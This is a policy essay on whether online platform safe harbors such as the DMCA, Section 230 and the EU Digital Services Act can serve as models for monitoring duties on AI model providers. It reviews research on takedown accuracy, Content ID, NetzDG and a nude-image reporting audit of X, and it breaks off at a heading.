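# Online platform safe harbors as models for monitoring duties on AI providers

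## What is a safe harbor, and what would it mean for an AI model?

A safe harbor is a rule that shields a company from liability for what its users do, usually on stated conditions. The best-known ones date from the late 1990s, when legislators had to decide how responsible internet companies should be for their users' conduct. A website that lets strangers post text, songs and videos will end up storing some defamation and some pirated films. Few companies would offer such a service if they were liable for every item, but if they were never liable, people harmed by the posts would have no practical way to get redress.

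Lawmakers have tried three designs, which differ in what sets off the company's duty and in what the company stands to lose.

| Design | What triggers a duty | What the company must do | What it loses if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice-and-takedown (US copyright law; EU rules for hosts) | A complaint, or other knowledge of specific unlawful material | Remove the material or cut off access promptly | Its shield, after which a court can decide whether it is liable |
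| Broad immunity (Section 230 in the US) | Nothing, for most claims | Nothing | Nothing, unless it helped create the content or an exception applies |
| Systemic-risk duties (EU rules for the largest services) | The size of the service | Assess, reduce and report risks from the service as a whole | Money, through fines from a regulator |

### Notice-and-takedown: the DMCA

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, protects services that carry data, make temporary copies of it, store it for users or link to it. The section is now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*. Subsection (c) covers services that store material for users, such as video sites. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls the arrangement a "grand bargain" in which internet companies avoid most liability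 for their customers' infringement and, in return, help copyright owners deal with it.

Before any complaint arrives, a host must name an agent to receive complaints and register that agent with the Copyright Office. It must also adopt a policy on repeat infringers and tell its users about it. It cannot earn money directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. Once a complaint arrives, the procedure follows a fixed order, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out.

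The takedown process starts when the copyright owner sends the host's agent a notice that identifies the work and the infringing copy, gives enough detail for the host to find that copy, and states a good-faith belief that nobody authorized the use. The penalty of perjury applies only to the sender's statement that he or she may act for the rights holder. A sender who is honestly wrong about infringement risks little, but one who knowingly misrepresents it owes damages to those the removal injures. A notice that lacks the essentials does not count as evidence that the host knew about the infringement.

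The host must then remove the material "expeditiously". Congress did not set a number of days, but the U.S. Copyright Office expects large services to move faster than small ones. The host does not have to judge whether the complaint is right. If it removes material in good faith and follows the remaining steps, the user cannot sue it over the removal, even if the material turns out to be lawful. Refusing a valid notice puts its safe harbor at risk. This gives hosts more reason to remove material than to keep it, and the worry is that they will take down lawful material because removing it is cheaper or safer than checking.

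After the host tells a user about a removal, the user can contest it with a counter-notice saying they believe the material was removed because of a mistake or a misidentification. The requirements for a counter-notice are stricter than those for the original complaint. The user must swear to that belief under penalty of perjury, give their name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.

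The host forwards the user's counter-notice to the complainant and restores the material after ten to fourteen business days, unless the complainant reports within that time that it has sued the user. Even if the complainant doesn't sue, the material stays down for at least two weeks, which matters much more for a campaign advertisement than for a holiday video.

Finally, the host must terminate the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". The statute defines neither "repeat infringers" nor "appropriate circumstances". The Copyright Office counts users as repeat infringers if they have repeatedly had material taken down, whether or not a court ever found that they infringed. This condition matters more than any single notice because a host without a reasonable termination policy loses the safe harbor altogether.

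A host usually learns of infringement through a notice, but it must also act when it has actual knowledge, meaning awareness of specific unlawful material, or "red flag" knowledge, meaning awareness of facts that make the infringement apparent. Under subsection (m) of the U.S. Code provision, a host does not have to monitor its service or seek out signs of infringement to qualify for the safe harbor. The one qualification is that it must accommodate "standard technical measures", which are tools that copyright owners and service providers have agreed on, through an open process, for identifying or protecting works. The Copyright Office notes that this duty applies to the extent that any such measures exist.

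None of this is compulsory. A host that ignores the notices it receives loses its protection against money damages, but the copyright owner still has to prove in court that the host is liable. A safe harbor of this kind gives companies a reason to cooperate, and that reason is stronger the more they fear a lawsuit.

### Broad immunity: Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act grew out of two libel cases, recounted in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024). In 1991 a federal court compared CompuServe, an early online service, to a newsstand, which is liable for libelous material only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel. In 1995 a New York court held CompuServe's competitor Prodigy to the stricter standard for newspapers. Prodigy had used screening software and "Board Leaders" to delete offensive messages, and the court took this as editorial control.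 Moderating its boards therefore exposed Prodigy to more liability than CompuServe, which had left its boards alone. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 in part to overturn the Prodigy decision.

Under the section's main provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The protection therefore covers other people's content but not the company's own. For example, a company could be protected for a user's review but liable for the summary its staff wrote above it. The authorship of an AI model's output therefore matters under this statute. A companion provision protects services that remove objectionable material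 in good faith.

Section 230 protects a platform even after it has been notified of harmful content, which is the sharpest contrast with the DMCA. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an unknown user had posted advertisements for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's home telephone number as the contact. Zeran received threats and complained to the company, which removed the advertisement, but a similar one soon appeared. He argued that America Online, like a newsstand, had to act once it knew about the posts. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that liability based on knowledge would push services to restrict speech and discourage them from policing their own boards. Most other federal appeals courts have adopted that reasoning, although several judges, including Justice Clarence Thomas, have doubted it.

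The immunity also covers claims that a company failed to monitor its site. In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), a teenager assaulted by another user argued that the site should have had basic safety measures. The court treated monitoring, screening and deleting content as part of a publisher's role, and dismissed the claim. Courts have allowed some narrower claims. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the court allowed a claim that a company should have warned users after it allegedly learned from an outside source that rapists were using its site to find victims. The court noted that the company could have given this warning without removing any content or changing how it monitored its site.

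Congress wrote several exceptions into the section. Federal criminal law still applies in full. So does intellectual property law, which is why the DMCA governs copyright complaints instead. The section also doesn't affect electronic communications privacy law or state law consistent with the section. In 2018, Congress added an exception for certain sex-trafficking claims and prosecutions.

Section 230 is less settled than it was. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that it is a defense against liability and not an immunity from being sued. In *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, a post on the technology site Techdirt, Mike Masnick (2026) objects that the section's main benefit was to end weak cases as early as possible. A House bill from December 2025 would end the section after December 31, 2026. The bill was still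 in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's legislative tracking page, *H.R. 6746 (119th) Bill Overview*.

### The European Union: a shield for hosts and a limit on monitoring

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to all online intermediaries in the EU since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. It kept a liability protection that European hosts had had since 2000. Under Article 6 of the text that the Council of the European Union adopted in 2022, a host is not liable for what users store with it if it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content, or if it acts expeditiously once it knows. For damages claims, the host must also act once it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. The structure resembles that of the DMCA, but the DSA covers every kind of illegal content, not just copyright infringement.

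The DSA's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, clarify what counts as knowledge. A host can gain it from its own investigations or from a notice precise enough for a diligent company to recognize the illegality. A general awareness that some users store illegal things does not count, nor does indexing or recommending uploads. But a host loses the protection if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the information or control over it. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* traces that test to the EU Court of Justice, which developed it in Louis Vuitton's case against Google and L'Oréal's case against eBay.

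Article 7 addresses the Prodigy problem. A host does not lose its safe harbor solely because it voluntarily searches for illegal content, so long as it does so diligently and in good faith. But this protection covers only the search. A host that finds illegal content has actual knowledge of it, and must remove it or face liability.

Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general obligation on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look for signs of illegal activity. Companies may scan everything on their own initiative, subject to other law. Authorities may still order a host to deal with specific content, and the recitals expressly allow monitoring obligations "in a specific case".

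The DSA also places systemic-risk duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU (the threshold given in the encyclopedia entry *Digital Services Act*). Those services must assess the risks that their whole design and operation create, take steps to reduce them, and report on what they did.

### From hosts to model providers

An AI model reaches the public in one of two main ways, and what its developer can see depends on which one is used. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (Henderson, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between the model creator, who trains a model, the model deployer, who hosts it and offers access to it, and the user. When access is through an API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program sends requests to another, the creator is often the deployer too. The model runs on servers that the company controls, so the company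 can log every request and answer, refuse a request or close an account.

With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine the model's behavior, and run the model themselves. The user becomes the deployer, so the company that trained the model never receives the user's requests and has no account to close. "Model provider" here means a company that develops a model and makes it available by either route.

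Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and acting on evidence of how people use or misuse a model after release and how it fails. For a model behind an API, this can mean scanning requests for attempts to write malware, or noticing that one customer's accounts are all running the same fraud. For an open-weight model, the evidence has to come from other sources, such as victims, security researchers or the businesses that run copies.

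The phrase "safe harbor" also has a separate meaning in AI policy. Some researchers have asked AI companies for a safe harbor under which they would promise not to sue or ban outsiders who probe models for flaws in good faith. Only the safe harbors in platform law, which protect a company from claims about its users, bear on whether a model provider should have to watch for misuse.

The classic safe harbors are an awkward template for a monitoring duty because they let companies avoid watching their users. The DMCA's protection does not depend on monitoring, Section 230 defeats many claims that a service should have monitored, and the DSA forbids states to require general monitoring. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the shared logic of digital law since the 1990s, in which liability arises from an actual breach, such as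 keeping illegal material after learning of it, and not from a failure to anticipate harm. A monitoring duty on model providers would reverse that logic, while a safe harbor copied unchanged would let them avoid monitoring.

Legislators could instead make monitoring a condition of the safe harbor. Henderson and colleagues suggest something close to this for copyright, with DMCA-like safe harbors for deployments that use strong technical measures against infringing output. Whether a company qualified would then depend on what it does before anyone complains. But a safe harbor gives companies a reason to monitor only if they would otherwise risk liability. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which the Congressional Research Service cites, the US Supreme Court found a platform not liable under an anti-terrorism law, whether or not Section 230 protected it. A model provider in that position would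 gain nothing from a safe harbor and would have no reason to meet its conditions.

A direct legal duty to monitor, with penalties for neglect, avoids that weakness. If model providers count as intermediaries in the EU, the duty would have to be narrow enough to comply with Article 8. Under either approach, the law must also specify what a provider has to do when its monitoring finds something. If knowledge alone ends the safe harbor, each additional check exposes the provider to more liability, much as Prodigy's moderation led a court to treat it as a publisher in 1995.

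## How accurate was notice-and-takedown?

Hosts do not have to judge the complaints they receive, so the accuracy of notice-and-takedown depends on how good those complaints are and how many bad ones hosts catch anyway. Both are hard to observe because notices pass privately between companies. Most of what researchers know comes from Lumen, a public archive that Google has been sending takedown notices to since 2002.

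### How many complaints were flawed

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, collected every unredacted notice in the archive from May to October 2013. The 288,675 notices contained just over 108 million requests, since a single notice can list thousands of links. Almost all the requests were for Google to drop a link from its web search, which hides a page from searchers but leaves it online. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,826 requests and, with a team of law students, compared what each sender claimed to own with what the link led to.

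In 4.2% of the requests, the material targeted for removal plainly did not match the copyrighted work. One request to protect songs by the singer Usher targeted a film called *The House of Usher*, and one for the HBO series *Girls* targeted an episode of *New Girl*. Across the full set, 4.2% is about 4.5 million requests.

The team also reported that 28.4% of requests were questionable for other reasons. In 10.6% it was hard to tell which material the sender meant, usually because the link led to a page of search results. At least 4.6% did not properly identify the copyrighted work, and 7.3% targeted something that might be fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying, for example for parody or teaching. These groups overlap. The report's summary puts the questionable share at "nearly 30%".

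A "questionable" request was not necessarily wrong. A sender who pointed to a page of search results filled in the form badly but may still have been the victim of piracy, and the coders did not try to settle whether any particular use was fair. The 4.2% is therefore the better figure for outright error. Both figures may be too low, because in 26% of cases the material had already disappeared by the time the coders looked, and they treated those requests as valid unless they found another problem.

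Urban and colleagues cite Google's self-reported takedown rate of 97.5%, which means that it rejected about 2.5% of requests. That is less than the share of requests that named the wrong work altogether. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of requests and the sample has a margin of error of about two points, but it suggests that Google granted some plainly mistaken requests.

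Software sent nearly all of those requests, but requests sent by hand were no more accurate. The same team reviewed 1,732 requests to Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, and found 70.2% questionable. One woman had sent more than half of the sample. None of her requests concerned copyright, and most pointed to written comments about her that she considered defamatory or threatening. Without her requests, the questionable share was 36.8%.

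A single sender also dominates the sample in a 2018 study by Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren, summarized in Daphne Keller's survey of over-removal research from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. They examined 9,890 links to Israeli websites from Lumen and found that 66% of the requests were about damaged reputations, most of them from one abusive requester. Among the genuine copyright requests, at least 88% identified clear infringement and only 5% targeted material that was probably lawful. This is the most favorable result for notice-and-takedown in the literature.

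Many complaints were already doubtful before automation. In 2006 Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter published a review of all 876 notices that the archive received between January 2002 and August 2005, when people still wrote most of them individually. Urban and colleagues recount that 31% raised serious questions about the copyright claim itself, and nearly 10% failed to meet the statute's requirements for a notice. According to the Stanford survey, 55% of the notices involved disputes between competitors, who have a motive to exaggerate.

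### The critics' objections

The 2016 study drew quick criticism from supporters of copyright owners. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* attacked the study's funding and data. It argued that news reports were wrong to say that almost 30% of all piracy takedown requests are problematic, because the study had examined only the notices in Lumen, which mostly went to Google. Madigan and Hartline's *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate* called the study overblown and said it used incomplete data to support dubious policy recommendations.

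The report answers part of this by disclosing a gift from Google and a grant from the Sloan Foundation, and by stating that neither funder directed the work or saw the results before publication. It also warns against extending the findings to all takedown notices, since Google received 99.4% of the notices in the dataset. Its authors published a longer reply in 2017, which Keller found very persuasive, though she had worked on removals at Google for years.

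Critics are right that headlines overgeneralized the 30% figure. It describes requests to one search engine over six months, and the data exclude YouTube, where many copyright disputes happen. But this does not show that complaints to other services were any better. Researchers could learn how other companies behaved only by sending them false complaints or asking them directly.

### What hosts did with false complaints

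In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom opened accounts with ten internet providers and used them to post a famous 19th-century political essay whose copyright had long expired. It then complained to each provider under another name, falsely claiming to own the copyright. Seven of the ten providers removed the essay.

Researchers at Oxford ran a smaller test with a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), using one British and one American provider. The British company removed the passage without question. The American company first asked the complainant for the formal statements that the DMCA requires, including the one made under penalty of perjury. In India, Rishabh Dara sent companies increasingly unreasonable requests and found considerable over-removal. Some companies acted on clearly invalid claims, and some took down material he had not complained about.

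The Dutch and British tests are small and two decades old, and the Oxford comparison involves only one company per country. But the researchers wrote the complaints themselves and knew they were false, so these tests can measure how companies respond to false complaints in a way the Lumen studies cannot.

Urban and colleagues used confidential surveys and interviews to study the practices of 29 online services and six large senders of notices. Four of the services said they removed everything they were asked to. Most said they took material down when they were unsure. The exceptions tended to be services with loyal users and few complaints. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, received 21 requests in 2014 and rejected 76%, while the discussion site Reddit received 176 and rejected 62%.

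There is much less research on the opposite error, in which unlawful material stays up after a complaint. The exceptions include studies of NetzDG (Germany's law on removal deadlines) and an audit of how X handled intimate images.

### Why removal is the safer choice

The interviews point to a simple calculation, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that a post is worth $5 to a host in advertising and goodwill. Suppose also that if the host keeps the post and the complaint turns out to be valid, it will lose its safe harbor and owe $10,000. Removal is then the cheaper choice whenever

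*chance that the claim is valid × damages > value of the post to the host*

With these numbers, the host should remove the post if the chance that the claim is valid exceeds 5 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in 2,000. A host that is 99% sure the post is lawful still faces an expected loss of $100 if it keeps the post, but loses only $5 if it removes it. A $20 legal check isn't worthwhile either, because the post is worth only $5 to the host. This calculation leaves out the post's value to its author and readers. A model provider that lost its shield after a complaint would face the same choice about a customer's access.

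The stakes are often higher than in this example. US copyright law allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work without proof of loss. One company with a careful review board told Urban and colleagues that each decision to leave disputed material up amounted to "betting the company". Another said its staff would search its servers six times for material that a notice described badly, for fear of missing it.

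Little deters wrongful notices or removals. A sender who knowingly lies owes only the damages someone can prove, and the interviewed companies thought such lawsuits too slow and costly to bring. Users could in theory sue a host for a wrongful removal, but many hosts rule that out in their terms of service. The hosts that did resist notices mostly said they wanted to protect their users and their reputation with them. In the example, this corresponds to putting a higher value on each post.

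### Why few users object

Counter-notices are supposed to correct these mistakes, but hardly anyone used them. Only one of the companies and senders interviewed for the 2016 study received more than a handful a year, and some large services that handled thousands of notices received none. The procedure barely exists for search results, because the DMCA does not require a search engine to tell a website's owner that it has removed a link.

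Where users can object to a takedown, many are afraid to reveal their name and address and risk a lawsuit from a company with far better lawyers. One company reported cases in which allegedly abusive ex-husbands filed complaints about their ex-wives' pictures to get the women's current addresses.

Jon Penney tested this reluctance in a survey of 1,296 people, published in 2019 and summarized by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. He asked them to imagine that they or a friend had received notice of a removal under a DMCA-like law. Only 34% said they would challenge a removal they believed was wrong. Women and people with strong privacy concerns were less willing than others. Many respondents also expected to become more cautious afterwards, and 72% said they would be less likely to share things they had made themselves.

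These were answers to hypothetical questions, and other evidence on what people do is mixed. In a survey for a 2020 French government report, 58% of internet users who had had an upload blocked by a platform said they had challenged the most recent block, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. Blocking by a platform's filter may feel less threatening than a legal complaint, which could explain why more people objected. In a separate study, nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts targeted by DMCA requests posted 3.2% fewer tweets after the notice, a much smaller effect than Penney's respondents predicted for themselves.

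Counter-notices can be dishonest too. One sender told Urban and colleagues that it had received seven in two years, after sending Google nearly 9,000 notices. Two resulted from its own administrative errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites that knew it would not sue them there. The threat of a lawsuit deters nervous users with a good case more than it deters pirates who are out of legal reach.

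Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a different procedure in an experiment that the Stanford survey also describes. A user who objects to a removal can pay a deposit and take the case to an independent body. If the user wins, they get the deposit back and the platform pays for the process. Under this procedure, more users challenged removals, platforms had less reason to remove everything, and the number of correctly decided cases rose significantly.

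With the invented numbers, this remedy could work or fail depending on how many users object. Suppose the host must pay $200 each time a user wins, and the complaint has a 1% chance of being valid. If half of the users with lawful posts object, removal costs the host about $99 in expected fees plus the $5 the post is worth to it. That is slightly more than the $100 it risks by keeping the post, so the host keeps it. If only 34% object, as in Penney's survey, removal costs about $72 and the host removes the post. The remedy therefore depends on a procedure that ordinary users are willing to use. An experiment can show that the incentives favor keeping lawful posts, but not how many people would pay a deposit to contest a film studio's complaint.

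### From notices to filters

Congress designed the DMCA for complaints that people write and read one at a time. Google received 4,275 notices in 2009 and 441,370 in 2012, and the 2012 notices contained more than 54 million takedown requests. Copyright owners had begun to hire specialist firms whose software searches the web and sends complaints automatically. According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*, Google Search processed more than five billion takedown requests in 2025, and one firm, Link-Busters, sent more than 3.2 billion of them.

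Google removed about 54% of the links reported that year. Another 35% were not in its index, so it blacklisted them to keep them from appearing later. About 8% were duplicates, and it declined to act on roughly 3%. Complaints arrived at nearly 10,000 a minute, too many for staff to read, and the site assumes that an algorithm approves most of them unless something is clearly wrong.

Urban and colleagues found three groups of services. Most of those they interviewed still received few notices and had people read them. Some received so many that they processed them by machine. Others went further than the law requires by giving trusted copyright owners the power to remove material directly, blocking new copies of files they had already taken down, or scanning every upload. The researchers interviewed too few companies to be certain, but services overwhelmed by notices apparently tended to add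 such measures.

The best-known filter is YouTube's Content ID, described in Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*. Approved copyright owners, such as film studios and record labels, give YouTube copies of their works. YouTube makes a digital fingerprint of each copy and checks uploaded videos against these fingerprints. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track the video's viewing statistics, or leave the video up and collect the advertising money.

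YouTube's Content ID made 2.5 billion claims in 2025, up 14% from the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Those claims made up 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site and came from just 4,454 copyright owners. In more than 90% of cases, the owner chose to collect the video's revenue. Removal, the DMCA's only remedy, has become rare on YouTube, the largest video site.

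Uploaders disputed 0.51% of the claims, or about 12.8 million, and won 67% of those disputes, so roughly 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total, failed after a dispute. That percentage is not a reliable error rate. The EFF, a digital rights group, reports that uploaders feel pressure not to dispute claims and fear losing their channels if they do, so some wrong claims may go undisputed. Some of the claims that failed may also have been valid, because an uploader wins when the claimant does not respond in time.

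An independent test produced much worse figures. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, uploaded several thousand videos in private mode to see which ones Content ID would flag. They report a rate of 45% for both over-enforcement (videos wrongly flagged) and under-enforcement. The test set covered different types of copyrighted works, so there is no reason to expect the same rates among ordinary videos. But the test avoids the main weakness of the dispute figures because it does not depend on uploaders to complain.

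The researchers thought the matching technology was advanced and mostly blamed YouTube's rules about who may use it. "Copyright trolls", who claim works that are not theirs, caused the false matches, while works from independent labels got weaker protection than those from major labels. YouTube says it restricts access to prevent abuse. In 2025, its reviewers judged more than 6% of removal requests through the public web form, which anyone can use, to be likely false claims of ownership. The rate of attempted abuse through the form was more than ten times that of its other tools. Vetting complainants seems to keep out many false claims, but it does not stop approved partners from making them, and it leaves small copyright owners with weaker tools.

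YouTube built a system that checks everything its users upload. The DMCA does not require this, but the volume of notices, the fear of lawsuits and a share of the advertising money were enough incentive. Smaller services told Urban and colleagues that they could not afford such systems and worried that courts might one day expect them to have one. If model providers followed the same pattern, the largest would monitor without any legal duty, and a rule that made their practice the standard would burden small providers most.

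### *Cox v. Sony* and the liability behind the shield

A company's incentive to over-remove content depends on the damages it fears. On March 25, 2026, the US Supreme Court gave internet access providers much less reason to fear damages in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

Cox sells internet connections to millions of homes. Over two years it received at least 163,148 notices accusing its customers of infringing copyright, and it cut off 32 customers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Sony and other copyright owners sued, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court rejected their claim of vicarious liability, which applies to companies that profit from infringement they could control, but upheld their claim of contributory liability because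 Cox had kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory liability requires intent, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing that the company induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that liability cannot rest only on "knowledge of infringement and insufficient action to prevent it" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable*, 2026). Seven Justices joined the opinion. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but would have allowed claims that a company aided and abetted infringement.

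The copyright owners had argued that the DMCA's safe harbor would make no sense unless companies were liable for serving known infringers. The Court rejected this argument. According to JD Supra's *ISPs Off the Hook*, the safe harbor creates defenses and does not impose liability. Cox therefore did not need the safe harbor to win. Less than two weeks later, the Court also threw out a $46.7 million verdict against a Texas internet provider.

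The decision weakens the bargain Congress made in 1998. If ignoring notices does not make an access provider liable, it has much less reason to cut off repeat infringers to qualify for the safe harbor. The effect on hosts is less clear. The Court's test for contributory liability is not limited to access providers, but a host stores the infringing copies itself and may face other claims. The Court did not review vicarious liability.

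Suppose that, in the earlier example, only one valid complaint in 10,000 now led to the $10,000 in damages. Even if the host knew a complaint was valid, ignoring it would cost $1 on average, less than the $5 the post is worth. The host would have no financial reason to remove any post, lawful or pirated. The studies of over-removal all date from before the ruling, when companies told researchers that they would "live or die" by the safe harbor. The studies therefore show how companies behave when they fear being sued, and those companies may behave differently once that fear has faded.

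## Did removal deadlines and fines reduce the harm?

Notice-and-takedown relies on a company's fear of losing a lawsuit. Some legislators doubted that this was enough, or wanted to protect people other than copyright owners, so they added deadlines and fines. Germany did this for hate speech in 2017, and the United States for intimate images in 2025.

Removal deadlines and fines can change what platforms do without changing how many people are harmed. Anyone can test how a platform responds by reporting material and seeing whether and when it is removed. The effect on harm is harder to measure, because the same material can reappear on another site and because researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the law.

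### An audit of X

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how X (formerly Twitter) handled reports of nude images before any federal law required platforms to remove such images. The researchers used an AI model to make five nude pictures of fictional women, and checked with facial-recognition and image-search tools that none resembled a real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, then reported 25 of the 50 posts through X's copyright form and the other 25 through its form for non-consensual nudity. In the copyright reports, the complainant wrote that she owned the copyright, and in the nudity reports, that the photo showed her. In both, she wrote that she had not consented to the post.

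X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average, but removed none of the other 25 in three weeks. It temporarily suspended the five accounts in the copyright group. The other five accounts faced no consequences, although X's policy called for the immediate and permanent suspension of anyone who first posts such an image.

X risked losing its safe harbor if it ignored a copyright notice. Ignoring a nudity report carried much less risk, because the nudity policy was X's own rule and Section 230 shielded it from most claims over users' posts. The DMCA sets no deadline in hours, yet X acted on copyright notices within about a day. The risk of liability apparently mattered more than a fixed time limit.

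This was a small test of one platform. The accounts were new and had few followers, and the median post got seven views, so X might have responded differently to an image that was spreading. The copyright reports also contained more detail, because X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a shorter version. But a result of 25 to 0 is too lopsided to be due to chance. It doesn't show that X judged the claims accurately, since X granted every copyright claim even though each came from an invented person at a randomly generated address.

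Copyright is a poor remedy for most victims. Whoever takes a photo owns the copyright, so a woman can claim a selfie but usually not a picture a former partner took of her. X also forwards the complainant's name and address to the account that posted the image. When the researchers reported one copy of a picture in a trial run, X left the duplicates online, even those on the same account.

### How Germany's NetzDG worked

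The Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) became law in October 2017, and its penalties applied from January 2018. It covered social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. A platform had to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and decide harder cases within seven days. It did not have to search for illegal posts itself. It had to publish a report twice a year on the complaints it received and how it handled them.

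*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) gives the maximum fine as €50 million, while *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) gives it as €5 million. The size of the fine may matter less than what triggered it. The authorities could fine a platform only for failings such as a badly run complaints system or a faulty report, not for a wrong decision about a single post. Legislators chose this rule to discourage platforms from deleting anything doubtful. By September 2021 only one fine had become final, which Facebook paid for errors in a compliance report.

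Twitter's figures for 2018 suggest that it did not simply grant every request. It received close to 500,000 reports and removed at least 50,000 tweets, or roughly one tweet for every ten reports. The ratio is imprecise because several people can report the same tweet, but it is far below the 97.5% of copyright requests that Google said it granted. One plausible reason is that Twitter could not be fined for a single refusal.

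### Did Twitter become less hateful?

Jiménez Durán and colleagues collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for "refugee". They scored each one with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates what share of readers would find a text rude or disrespectful. "I don't like refugees" scores 0.41 and "Refugees are trash" scores 0.8.

A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the law's effect with everything else that changed in German politics. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that the law should affect strongly with the change in a group that it should affect less:

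*estimated effect = change among exposed users − change among other users*

Suppose the average score fell from 0.60 to 0.50 among exposed users and from 0.32 to 0.30 among other users. The estimated effect of the law would be a fall of 0.08, because exposed users' scores would probably have fallen by 0.02 without it. The method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the law, as they did before it.

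When exposed users were defined as those whose earlier tweets put them in the most toxic quarter, toxicity fell by 0.073, or 19% of the average score. When they were defined as followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), it fell by 0.018, or about 5%. The larger effect is roughly the difference between calling for "refugee scum" to leave Germany and calling for "these refugees" to leave, which is the same demand in milder words.

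The 5% figure is more reliable. The researchers picked the most toxic users by their scores before the law, and some of those people may only have been going through an unusually angry period. Their scores would have dropped afterwards even without the law. The researchers did not select AfD followers by score, so this problem does not affect that group.

A second problem is that both figures cover only tweets that had not been deleted when the researchers collected the data from Twitter's archive. If Twitter deleted the worst tweets and nobody changed how they wrote, the average score would still fall. Readers would then see less abuse, but the law would not have made anyone less abusive. The researchers think deletion and deterrence both played a part but say they cannot separate the two effects.

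Andres and Slivko compared Germany with Austria, where NetzDG did not apply but people speak the same language and Twitter had the same rules. They followed 1,337 users, mainly followers of the AfD and of Austria's far-right Freedom Party. In tweets about migration and related topics, the intensity of hate fell by about two percentage points more in Germany. The number of original hateful tweets fell by 10%, or about one insulting tweet per user every two months. Tweets on other subjects did not change.

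This second design also finds a modest fall, without selecting users by their past scores, which makes the 5% estimate more believable. But it has the same problem of missing data. Andres and Slivko drew their users from follower lists in May 2020, so the data leave out anyone Twitter had banned before then.

### Did violence fall?

Jiménez Durán and colleagues then looked at 10,080 recorded incidents against refugees. Most were damage to refugee homes, and 1,693 were assaults. The researchers could not see who had read what online, so they used the number of AfD Facebook followers per resident to estimate each town's exposure to anti-refugee posts. If online hate contributed to the attacks, the law should have reduced them most in the towns with the most followers per resident.

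After the law, incidents fell by an estimated 1% in towns with greater exposure, measured by AfD followers, relative to otherwise similar towns one standard deviation lower (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). A comparison between towns cannot detect an effect that all towns share, so this is not an estimate of the fall in attacks across Germany. The percentage is also approximate, because the incidents are spread over more than 70,000 combinations of town and quarter, most of which had none.

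Relative to other towns, attacks fell where the AfD had many Facebook followers but rose over the same period where it had many voters. This pattern is difficult to reconcile with rival explanations for the fall, including the obvious one that the refugee crisis was fading and far-right areas were calming down.

For a national estimate, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of 21 other countries whose hate-crime figures had tracked Germany's before the law. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer violent hate crimes a year than this mix predicted, counting all victims and not only refugees. This comparison is a weaker test than the one between towns, because many things besides NetzDG could have made Germany differ from other countries after 2017.

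The researchers suggest that deleting posts prevented attacks by making them harder to coordinate. The estimated effect was twice as large for incidents with several perpetrators as for incidents with one. Surveys of the same people in 2016 and 2018 showed no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees compared with those of non-users, so the law probably did not change minds.

The finding fits the coordination theory but is weak evidence for it. The researchers could establish the number of perpetrators in only 9% of cases. Within that 9%, group attacks also seem to have been more common than solo attacks, so they could have had a larger absolute drop even if both kinds of attack fell by the same proportion.

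### How many lawful posts did Germany lose?

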